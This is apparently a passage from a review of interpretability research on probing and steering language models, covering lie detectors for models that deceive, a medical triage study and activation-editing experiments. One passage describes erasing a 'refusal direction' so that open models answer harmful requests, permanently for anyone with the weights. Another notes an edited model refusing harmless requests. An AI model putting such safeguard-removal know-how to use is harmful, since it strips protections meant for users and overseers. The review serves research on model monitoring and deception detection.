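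The judge did best partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They had good reason to, since a model trained to say something false may simply have learned to repeat it, or may have come to believe it, and then it isn't lying. They found little evidence of contrary beliefs in most earlier model organisms. But to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers already need some way of detecting lies, so they test detectors on lies that were already detectable.

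One encouraging result was that, across 31 open models, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones, at least for lies the models were instructed to tell.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a lie detector can respond to wording. The study used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves. In the hardest part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B, which means it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Yet because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, checking whether a reply contained such a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations.

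To remove this clue, the researchers compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play separated the two no better than random directions did. A direction built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial, separated lies from honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. But a classifier given only the text could tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect their topics. With thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half the lies on any model.

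### Why a high score need not show knowledge

A probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Suppose the clinic's model represents "pregnant", "severe headache" and "blurred vision" as three separate features and never combines them. A probe trained on doctors' labels could learn to add the three together and flag any message that has them all. It would detect pre-eclampsia, but the medical knowledge would come from the labels. Even a linear probe could do this, because it works by adding up evidence.

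A probe may also track something that merely correlates with the label. In *Rift* (2026), a lie detector trained on one subject, such as geography, reached a perfect AUROC on science and history. However, every lie came from the same role-play prompt, which began by proposing a game of fiction, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the role-play prompt rather than lying.

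The information may also be present without affecting the output. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along the truth direction that worked across all their subjects, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones weakened slightly. Most directions specific to one subject strengthened that preference slightly. The general direction was the better detector, but the model didn't seem to use it to answer truthfully.

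Each problem needs a different check. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is memorising. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains a second probe on those labels, and tests it on new sentences containing the same words. Because the labels are meaningless, a high score shows that the probe can memorise which word goes with which label. If the real probe scores 95%, that is weak evidence about the model when the control scores 90%, but memorisation is a poor explanation when the control scores 55%. This check wouldn't catch the probe that adds up three symptoms, since that probe has learned a real rule. Training a classifier on the text alone can help there, because if it does as well as the probe, the activations may add nothing.

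Testing a probe on new distributions addresses the second problem, provided the suspected clue changes. *Rift* showed that its probe still worked on a different subject but didn't test it with a different prompt. Al Zami and colleagues apply the same idea more strictly by using identical replies, so that the clue stays fixed and only the truth varies.

To check whether a model uses the information, researchers can erase it. The simplest method removes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

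h becomes h − (w·h / w·w) w

If removing w changes the model's behaviour no more than removing a random direction does, the model probably didn't depend on w. It may still have used another copy of the same information. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that each predicted truth well across subjects, so erasing one would have left four. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure until no new linear probe can recover the property. Erasing that much may also damage other information, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model used the property.

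### When a reading counts as knowledge

Philosophers have proposed further conditions for crediting a model with a representation or a belief. Harding (*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, 2023) sets three. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, so that the model acts as if something false were true. Herrmann and Levinstein (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024) ask for accuracy, coherence (a statement and its negation shouldn't both be represented as true), uniformity across subjects, and use of the representation by the model.

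Suppose the clinic builds a probe that predicts whether statements such as "this medicine is safe in pregnancy" are true. The results below are invented.

| Criterion | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and accuracy | Medicines absent from the probe's training data | 94% right, against 70% for a classifier that sees only the text | Pass |
| Coherence | Each statement paired with its negation | Opposite verdicts in 91% of pairs | Pass |
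| Uniformity | Statements about food and travel in pregnancy | 58% right, where guessing gives 50% | Fail |
| Use | Erase the direction, then ask the model for advice | 2 of 100 replies change, as many as with a random direction | Fail |
| Misrepresentation | Push the activation for a dangerous medicine towards "safe" | The model still advises against it | Fail |

The activations contain information about which medicines are safe. But the probe's output isn't enough to show what the model believes, because the model's advice doesn't depend on the direction the probe reads. The model may well have beliefs about this, since it advised against the dangerous medicine, but the probe hasn't found the representation behind them.

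In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that such methods are too fragile to settle what a model believes. They want researchers to combine them with demanding tests of behaviour in many realistic settings. For the clinic, this could mean checking whether the model still warns against the medicine when the patient mentions her pregnancy only in passing, or when she insists that her sister took it safely. If it warns in some settings and recommends the medicine in others, a steady probe score isn't enough to conclude that it knows the danger.

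How much this matters depends on what the clinic wants to do. The probe is accurate on medicines, so software could use it to send doubtful drafts to a pharmacist, whatever the model believes. Using this direction to edit replies would probably fail, judging by the last two tests. The criteria also matter when a developer says a model "knew" its answer was wrong, because that implies the model could have answered correctly.

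### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no average benefit from adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to ordinary probing methods on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. If each SAE feature stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few relevant features should have less opportunity to pick up spurious clues from the training data. To test this, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added. Adding them made the results slightly worse when data was plentiful and gave no meaningful average advantage when data was scarce or one class was rare. When the researchers corrupted the labels or changed the style or language of the test texts, plain logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes.

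Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 with probes for harmful requests. They trained the probes on one set of prompts and jailbreaks and tested them on another. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. SAE probes that used a handful of features were almost perfect on prompts like those in training but transferred less well, the opposite of what the team had predicted. This and other disappointing results made the team less enthusiastic about SAE research.

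The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They cleaned the data before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws more simply, by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

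Marks, who co-wrote the 2023 truth study, objected that these experiments were a poor test of SAEs, because even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. He also said that a linear probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody learns anything from its direction. If he is right, the success of linear probes shows that activations are useful for monitoring, but gives little support to the hope that understanding models will make them safe.

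Results from 2026 have mostly strengthened the case against current SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, linear probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of an SAE at or near random values, so that it could learn much less. Its features still scored 0.69 in probing tests, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained SAE. In a separate test, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of 3,200 planted features, some common and some rare, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

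Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) don't think this discredits the idea of sparse features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, they trace the failures to the directions that SAEs learn, many of which point the wrong way. A slower method that solves for the active features separately for each input beat a common type of SAE on all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets they tried.

### What a probe can miss

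Barin-Pacela and colleagues also explain why a linear probe can fail even when the activations contain the information. Concepts overlap in the activations, so a property that a flat boundary would separate in the space of concepts may need a curved boundary in the space of activations. A linear probe can then be perfect on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones. In their example, a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. A typical model has around 4,000 dimensions. In theory, that is enough to recover the concepts with a nonlinear method, which would need about 920, but not with a linear one, which would need about 20,000.

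A low probe score may mean only that the researcher used the wrong kind of probe, layer or training data. A high score on new and varied inputs is much more informative. It can justify having a person review the cases the probe flags, once the developer has measured how many false alarms it raises in ordinary use.

Neither score shows whether editing the model's activations can correct its reply. Basu and colleagues tested this in their triage study by changing the activations and counting how many replies got better and how many got worse.

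## A medical triage experiment: near-perfect reading, few corrections

Basu and colleagues published their triage study of 400 cases in March 2026. A physician wrote 200 of the cases as short vignettes. The other 200 were anonymised messages and notes about patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard and 256 were benign. The hazards included obstetric emergencies, severe allergic reactions, drug interactions, confused medication lists and breaches of privacy.

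The researchers tested two open models. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a small chat model that Alibaba released in 2024. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts that a user can turn up or down. The researchers told each model that a care coordinator had shared a patient's message, and asked it to recommend an action if the message contained a hazard and otherwise to reassure. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911", "call your doctor" and "same day", and counted a hazard as detected if any of them appeared.

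Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. A linear probe on its activations at layer 23 reached an AUROC of 0.982 on held-out cases. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases, so it barely distinguished the two.

### Four attempts at correction

Basu and colleagues overwrote the concepts directly in Steerling-8B. For each case, they used only the other cases to pick the 20 concepts most associated with hazards, then fixed those concepts at a value between 0 and 1 while the model wrote its reply. They tested this on the 132 hazards in the physician's vignettes, of which the model had caught 47 and missed 85.

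They made the other edits in Qwen. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 14 and found 3,695 features that differed significantly between hazards and benign cases. They then set the strongest of these features to either their average level in the hazards Qwen had caught or twice that level.

They also used the logit lens to look for words such as "911", "emergency" and "ambulance" among the model's likely next words. These words never came near the top at any layer. But at layer 22 the average activation for caught hazards differed clearly from the average for missed ones, so the researchers steered along that difference, with α again setting the strength:

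v = (average for caught − average for missed) / length of that difference

They call this activation patching, although it adds an average difference instead of copying an activation from another run. Their last method, the truthfulness separator vector (TSV), uses the same formula one layer later, so two of the four methods are nearly the same.

The table shows the main results. The counts for Steerling-8B follow from the published percentages.

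| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to a high level seen in caught cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: SAE features, all settings | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
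| Qwen: layer 22 direction, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22 direction, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: TSV, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen: TSV, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 10 | Not run | Not run | Unknown |

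The strongest TSV edit did best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 (45% to 56%), but it still left 64 patients without the advice they needed. It corrected 19 misses and disrupted 4 correct detections. If corrections and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 400 tries, so the edit probably had an effect. With α at 5, the TSV had a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction of the same size had a net loss of 6, which suggests that the direction of the edit mattered as well as its size.

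### How Basu and colleagues explain the failures

For Steerling-8B, they point out that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, and that the chosen concepts were almost equally active in caught and missed hazards (averaging 0.053 and 0.051). They conclude that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's computation, so changing them has little effect.

They attribute the SAE's complete lack of effect to the residual stream, where information can travel around any single layer and later layers may overwrite or compensate for a change made at layer 14. From the logit lens, they infer that the model spreads its detection of hazards across many dimensions and doesn't express it as particular words. They suggest that the TSV captures only one of several independent factors that determine whether the model acts on a hazard it has detected. The TSV was only partly aligned with the difference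 between hazards and benign cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

They conclude that if someone can see an error inside a model but can't reliably correct it, oversight based on interpretability offers "weaker guarantees than commonly assumed". They want regulators to ask for evidence that a tool helps people correct errors, and they suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. They also say the knowledge-action gap could be a fundamental property of autoregressive models, which write one token after another. Their evidence for that comes from Qwen alone, because Steerling-8B isn't autoregressive. According to the documentation for Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the model starts from blanks and fills them in order of confidence.

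### How wide the gap really is

Basu and colleagues get the study's headline figure, a gap of 53 percentage points, by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity of 45.1% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, but those two measures aren't directly comparable.

It's possible to put Qwen's replies on the probe's scale. A yes-or-no reply gives only two scores, so many pairs of a hazard and a benign case are ties, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC then equals the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign cases correctly left alone):

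(0.451 + 0.844) / 2 ≈ 0.65

That compares with 0.98 for the probe. The appendix also allows a comparison of sensitivities. At layer 23 the probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it made 15 mistakes. It therefore caught at least 129 of the 144 hazards (90%) and raised at most 15 false alarms, compared with Qwen's 40. Measured this way, the gap in sensitivity is at least 44 points, which is smaller than the published figure but still large.

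However, the keyword search missed many replies that did recommend action. The prompt addresses a care coordinator, so a natural reply is "contact the patient's healthcare provider", but the search looked for "call your doctor". Basu and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations and report a refined search that raises Qwen's sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, or 105 of 144 hazards. So about half of the 79 replies first counted as misses did recommend action. The probe's lead in sensitivity could then be as small as 17 points.

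Keywords can also make a reply look better or worse than it is. "Rest, and call your doctor if it gets worse" would count as detecting a hazard even if the patient needed an ambulance. For a privacy breach, sensible advice to check the caller's identity would count as a miss unless it included one of the phrases. Steerling-8B detected eight of 13 obstetric emergencies but none of ten problems with medication lists, and it's hard to know how much of that difference comes from the scoring.

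The probe's own score needs checking too, because 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician's vignettes, compared with only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A probe could easily tell a tidy vignette from a real patient note. A classifier that labeled every vignette a hazard, regardless of its medical content, would have a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 73%, giving an AUROC of about 0.83.

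The source of the cases can't explain the whole score, though. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe got about 660 of them wrong. The physician's vignettes account for 8,976 pairs. Even if every mistake fell among those, the probe's AUROC on them would still be about 0.93. The same calculation gives a much weaker bound for the real messages, which are what a clinic would use the probe on. They included only 12 hazards, so the AUROC there could be anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.

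It's also unclear how much the probe depends on anything the model worked out. It already scored 0.96 at the first layer tested, and later layers added only about 0.02. This would be expected if words like "pregnant", "swelling" and "overdose" were enough to identify most hazards. A fair test would train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with the probe within each half of the data. A probe score can't support Basu and colleagues' much stronger claim that the model "knows that it knows" about a hazard and still fails to act.

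### What the edits actually tested

The Steerling-8B results look like noise. Setting hazard concepts to zero and raising them to a high level should have opposite effects, but the results were similar. Setting them to zero corrected 17 hazards and disrupted 25, while raising them corrected 19 and disrupted 24. More strangely, setting random concepts to zero, as a control, changed the outcome in 55 of 132 cases. If those concepts were drawn from the full list, this should have changed almost nothing, because nearly all concepts are already close to zero.

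A simpler explanation is that Steerling-8B's answers were unstable, and each edit just caused it to answer again. The model caught 36% of the physician's hazards. If it had answered every case again at that rate, it would have corrected about 30 misses and disrupted about 30 correct detections by chance. The random control corrected 26 and disrupted 29. Small changes in the text also changed the model's answers. When the researchers added a description of the patient's race or ethnicity, the number of hazards detected rose from 47 to between 49 and 64.

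Steerling-8B was a poor choice for this task anyway. The triage prompt consists of instructions, but Nguyen (2026) notes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that Steerling-8B is a base model, which means Guide Labs hadn't trained it to follow instructions.

Nguyen's own tests suggest that the concepts do have some control over the text. A judge model rated 2,000 passages for how strongly they expressed a chosen concept. Steering raised the average score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality score by 16%. Making a model write about tenancy law, one of the concepts in the demonstration, is easier than making it judge which patients are in danger. The software's documentation gives 2.0 as an example value for turning a concept up and −1.0 for turning one down, whereas Basu and colleagues stayed between 0 and 1.

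Basu and colleagues may also be wrong that the concepts contribute negligibly. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. But that share includes roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, in addition to the 33,732 named ones. Basu and colleagues changed only 20 named concepts at a time, so both findings could be true.

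The SAE test has a different problem. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Other researchers had released SAEs for the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in 2025, trained on 500 million activations, although Basu and colleagues say no ready-made one existed. Steering with single features from those SAEs drastically changed the model's replies. A weak SAE might well find features that differ between hazards and benign cases and still be useless for steering.

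Even so, a sufficiently strong edit should change some replies, for better or worse. Here no outcomes changed, even when the researchers edited random features. The later layers may have compensated, as Basu and colleagues suggest, but it is at least as likely that the edit was too small or that a bug kept it from reaching the model. They could have distinguished these explanations by using the same code to edit a feature known to change behaviour.

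Steering along the difference between caught and missed hazards is the only approach that seems to have worked, but it's hard to say how well. The appendix describes leaving each case out when choosing Steerling-8B's concepts, but doesn't mention doing so for the steering directions. If the researchers calculated those directions from the same 144 cases they then steered, the results may be too optimistic. With so few cases and vectors of 3,584 numbers, the difference between two averages can easily reflect chance features of the sample. The same doubt applies to the TSV's AUROC of 0.814 for telling caught hazards from missed ones.

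The faulty keyword search undermines the steering result more than the baseline, because it also decided which hazards went into the "missed" average. About half of those hazards had received advice to act, but in words the search didn't cover. The direction may therefore point partly from "contact the patient's provider" towards "call your doctor", and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording that make no difference to the patient. Basu and colleagues argue that the search doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered replies equally, but this doesn't address its effect on the direction itself.

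The published tables also don't show what steering did to the 256 benign cases. The best edit raised sensitivity by about 10 percentage points. If it also produced 27 extra false alarms, the false-positive rate would have risen by the same amount, and the edit would only have made the model more cautious. Among the real messages, 6% of which were hazards, the model would then catch about six more hazards and raise about 98 more false alarms per 1,000 messages.

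The study may also underestimate steering. The net gain from the TSV rose from 0 to 10 to 15 as α went from 1 to 5 to 10, and the researchers didn't go higher, so the best strength may be above 10. They also ran out of computing time before running the random control at 10. They edited one layer at a time, with one fixed direction for every kind of hazard, although a drug interaction and a privacy breach may need different corrections.

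So the experiment is much weaker evidence against interpretability in general than its four failures suggest. It gives no reason to trust a simple edit to fix a triage model, since even the best one left most of the recorded misses uncorrected and may have had harmful side effects that nobody measured. It also shows that a probe can sort these cases far better than Qwen's replies did. The experiment leaves open whether Qwen understood the danger and failed to act on it.

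### Later work on the same problem

No exact replication seems to have appeared. The closest study is *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), which tested three other small models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, on 60 triage cases and compared their multiple-choice answers with free text. Probes on SAE features from the patient's story identified emergencies with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in all three models, which supports the finding that urgency is decodable.

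The probes did worse at the last token before the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the AUROC there was 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 in Qwen3-8B, which is close to chance. So a model may represent the urgency while reading but retain little of it by the time it answers. That would help explain why a good probe doesn't guarantee a good answer. But the SAE for Qwen3-8B reconstructed activations with an error of about 34%, so it may have lost information that the activations contained.

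The researchers also tried editing Gemma 3 4B, and changed at most two of 60 answers. They cite this as consistent with the failures in Basu and colleagues' study, but their edits targeted the difference between multiple-choice and free-text prompts, not the difference between urgent and harmless cases. The edits were also small. Removing three features changed the activations by an average of 0.4% of their length, which the researchers consider too little to change the answer, and their strongest steering reached 6.7%. Basu and colleagues' appendix gives strengths only as absolute numbers, so readers can't tell how large an α of 10 was relative to the activations.

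Fraile Navarro and colleagues give another reason to be careful about what counts as a missed emergency, because they found that a model's accuracy can depend on the answer format. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55% of cases when it had to choose a letter and 72% when it answered freely, while Gemma 3 12B was right in 82% with letters and 72% in free text. In an earlier study of an asthma emergency, Fraile Navarro and two other researchers found that GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right advice every time in free text, but at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter. A clinic should check that the test format isn't causing the errors before it tries to repair a model's internals.

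Turning a reading into a correction has proved difficult in other experiments too. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried nine ways of steering the same Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,273 medical questions, and none changed its accuracy by as much as one percentage point. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations in several models, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none.

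## Steering experiments: which errors an edit to the activations can fix

Edits to activations have worked best on behaviours that a model can switch on or off, such as refusing a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Erasing the resulting direction at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests too, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

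This edit disables a safeguard instead of correcting an error, and anyone who has a model's weights can make the change permanent. With the permanent change, Qwen 7B answered 79% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 7%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had different directions rather than sharing a single one. For example, the directions for refusals on safety grounds were more like one another than like those for refusals of unclear requests. Yet steering along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

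Output format is another such switch. When users ask Gemma 2 2B for data in JSON, it always wraps the data in marks meant for displaying code. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) removed these marks by adding one direction to the activations. A model's final step stores a vector for each token, and an activation that points along a token's vector makes that token more likely. The researchers subtracted the vector for the code mark from the vector for the opening brace of clean JSON. Adding the difference at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every reply and left every answer correct, although it changed the activations by only 0.6% of their length. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The same direction also detected whether the model was about to write the marks. However, the edit was unnecessary, because telling the model not to use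 the marks also worked every time.

### Choosing among listed answers

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, corrected actual errors, though in a restricted setting. For each benchmark they trained a knowledge probe to predict which option was right and a prediction probe to predict which option the model would choose. Their method, KAPPA, changes the activation just enough to make the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. If k and p are the knowledge and prediction scores, and W holds the prediction probe's weights with one column per option, then

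h becomes h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

The last bracket is the gap between the scores, and the rest of the formula gives the smallest change to h that closes it. For example, with a single option, a weight vector of length 2 and a gap of 6, the activation moves 3 units along that vector. KAPPA therefore makes a different edit for each question, whereas ordinary steering adds the same direction every time.

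The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The KAPPA column shows the best of three settings, which edited one, three or six layers.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Fixed direction | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBQ-Religion (stereotypes about religion) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
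| BBH-Algorithmic (logic and procedures) | 45.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

Steering produced large gains on questions about misconceptions and stereotypes. Some of the gain probably comes from Llama simply answering "undetermined" more often, because that is the right answer to about half the stereotype questions and Llama had chosen it only 13 to 27% of the time. On most tests of factual knowledge, the probe was hardly more accurate than the model, so steering had little to correct.

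The last column shows that the probe alone did at least as well as KAPPA on all five benchmarks, so software could return the probe's choice without editing the activations. An edit is more useful when the model has to write its own answer. In that setting, KAPPA raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% but lowered it on school mathematics from 91.6% to 90.7%. The probes also need labelled questions from the same benchmark, and most probes transferred poorly to other benchmarks.

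### Errors of reasoning

Liu chose errors that steering should have had a good chance of fixing, because the model usually avoided them. Llama 3.1 8B answered each medical exam question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". A probe could tell overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. It was much worse at telling overthinking from other errors, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common group.

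Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 new questions. They included differences between averages, the probe's own weights, edits at several layers, and edits along several directions at once. None reliably raised accuracy, though the edits changed 38 to 56% of the answers in three configurations that Liu examined closely. Two of these edits made 2 to 3.6 right answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected, and the model began to choose one answer letter more often. The same software could make the model refuse requests, which suggests that a bug didn't cause these failures.

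The table compares steering with other ways of improving the answers. Starting accuracy varied from about 64% to 69%, and the majority vote used more random sampling than the steering tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of ten answers | +7.4 |
| Probe picks the best of ten answers | +5.3 |
| Small network trained to edit the activations | +2.8 |
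| Best of ten changes to the prompt | +0.6 |
| Steering with a direction for each kind of error | −0.2 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer | −5.9 |
| Steering along the direction shared by all errors | −12.1 |

A majority vote corrects every overthinking error because Liu defined overthinking as a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. The overall gain of 7.4 points is more informative because it covers every question in the test. The vote needs no access to activations, but it uses ten times as much computation.

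The probe was still useful for deciding when to abstain. When the model answered only the 60% of questions with the best probe scores, its accuracy was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the whole test. But the probe's AUROC was only 0.610, compared with 0.635 for asking the model how confident it was. The probe's main advantage is that it doesn't change the model's answers, whereas asking for a confidence level lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

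In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task. They trained a tiny model of 3 million weights on a number puzzle called ChainSearch. The model might have to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It can do this by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75, but if it starts by multiplying 6 by 75, it reaches a dead end and has to backtrack. A computer can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers knew exactly where the reasoning went wrong.

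By the end of the model's working, a probe could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. Steering towards correctness didn't help. In the best tests on 256 puzzles, it corrected five answers and disrupted three or four. Steering at more points in the working mostly caused more harm.

The researchers also trained vectors directly to make the right final answer more likely, without relying on error detection. Those vectors gave no consistent benefit either. So even if the direction that detects an error is the wrong one to steer along, that can't fully explain the failure.

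### Invented places and unknown facts

Galeone and colleagues found a sharper contrast between detection and correction when they asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet a probe separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The way the invented names look may partly explain this result, but a component of the model also distinguished famous real names from obscure ones almost perfectly.

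The researchers subtracted the average activation for real names from the average for invented ones. The resulting direction detected invented names perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. They had more success with directions built from the output vectors of chosen words. One of these detection directions ran from confident openings such as "The" and "Paris" towards cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on 50 real questions.

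The researchers then rotated this direction 15 degrees towards a refusal direction they had built from words such as "No" and "cannot". On a new set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. On these questions, however, the researchers compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier test on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one answer. Steering clearly helped, but there is little evidence that rotating the direction made it more effective.

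If a model names a capital for Norlandia, a fictional country, switching to a refusal corrects the error. For a real place, a refusal only avoids the error. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) separated these outcomes using 4,000 factual questions and three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Each model gave one main answer and five random samples. The researchers then steered each model towards "unknown" and examined three kinds of wrong answer separately.

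| Kind of wrong answer | What the samples showed | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | None right, and at most two repeated the error | 18 to 44 points more abstentions |
| Confident | None right, and at least four repeated the error | 2 to 5 points more abstentions |
| Right answer reachable | At least one right | 3 to 11% of answers corrected |

A random direction that disturbed unrelated text as much as the chosen one added only 1 to 9 points of abstention on uncertain errors, so the choice of direction mattered there. But the random direction also corrected 6 to 9% of the errors in the last row, about as many as the chosen direction did. These percentages are rough because each model made only 33 to 71 such errors. Sadeghi and Becker think that any small change to the activations can change an answer that was nearly tied with another. Steering made the models abstain more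 often, but there is no sign that it helped them recall the fact. It also did least for confident errors, which users may find hardest to spot.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that predict a behaviour differ from those that steer it. Statistics alone can produce such a difference. Imagine a triage model whose activations have only two dimensions. Emergencies average 3 units higher than harmless messages on the first and 1 unit higher on the second. Within each group, the variance is 9 on the first dimension and 0.1 on the second. If the dimensions vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.33 and 10. The probe relies almost entirely on the second dimension because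 it separates the groups more reliably. But a push along the probe's direction barely changes the first dimension, where most of the difference between the groups lies.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a series of directions that ran from the best probe to the plain difference between averages. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly. The best probes for truthfulness had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but they moved the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference between averages did. Steering worked best nearer the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations across layers and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For sentiment, though, the best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages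 in the main tests.

Galeone and colleagues found that their two word-based directions for invented names had a cosine of only 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. If someone pushes the activation a distance s along the detection direction, it moves 0.12s along the refusal direction. Moving it 3 units towards refusal therefore takes a push of

3 / 0.12 = 25 units

and the movement in other directions is

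√(25² − 3²) ≈ 24.8 units

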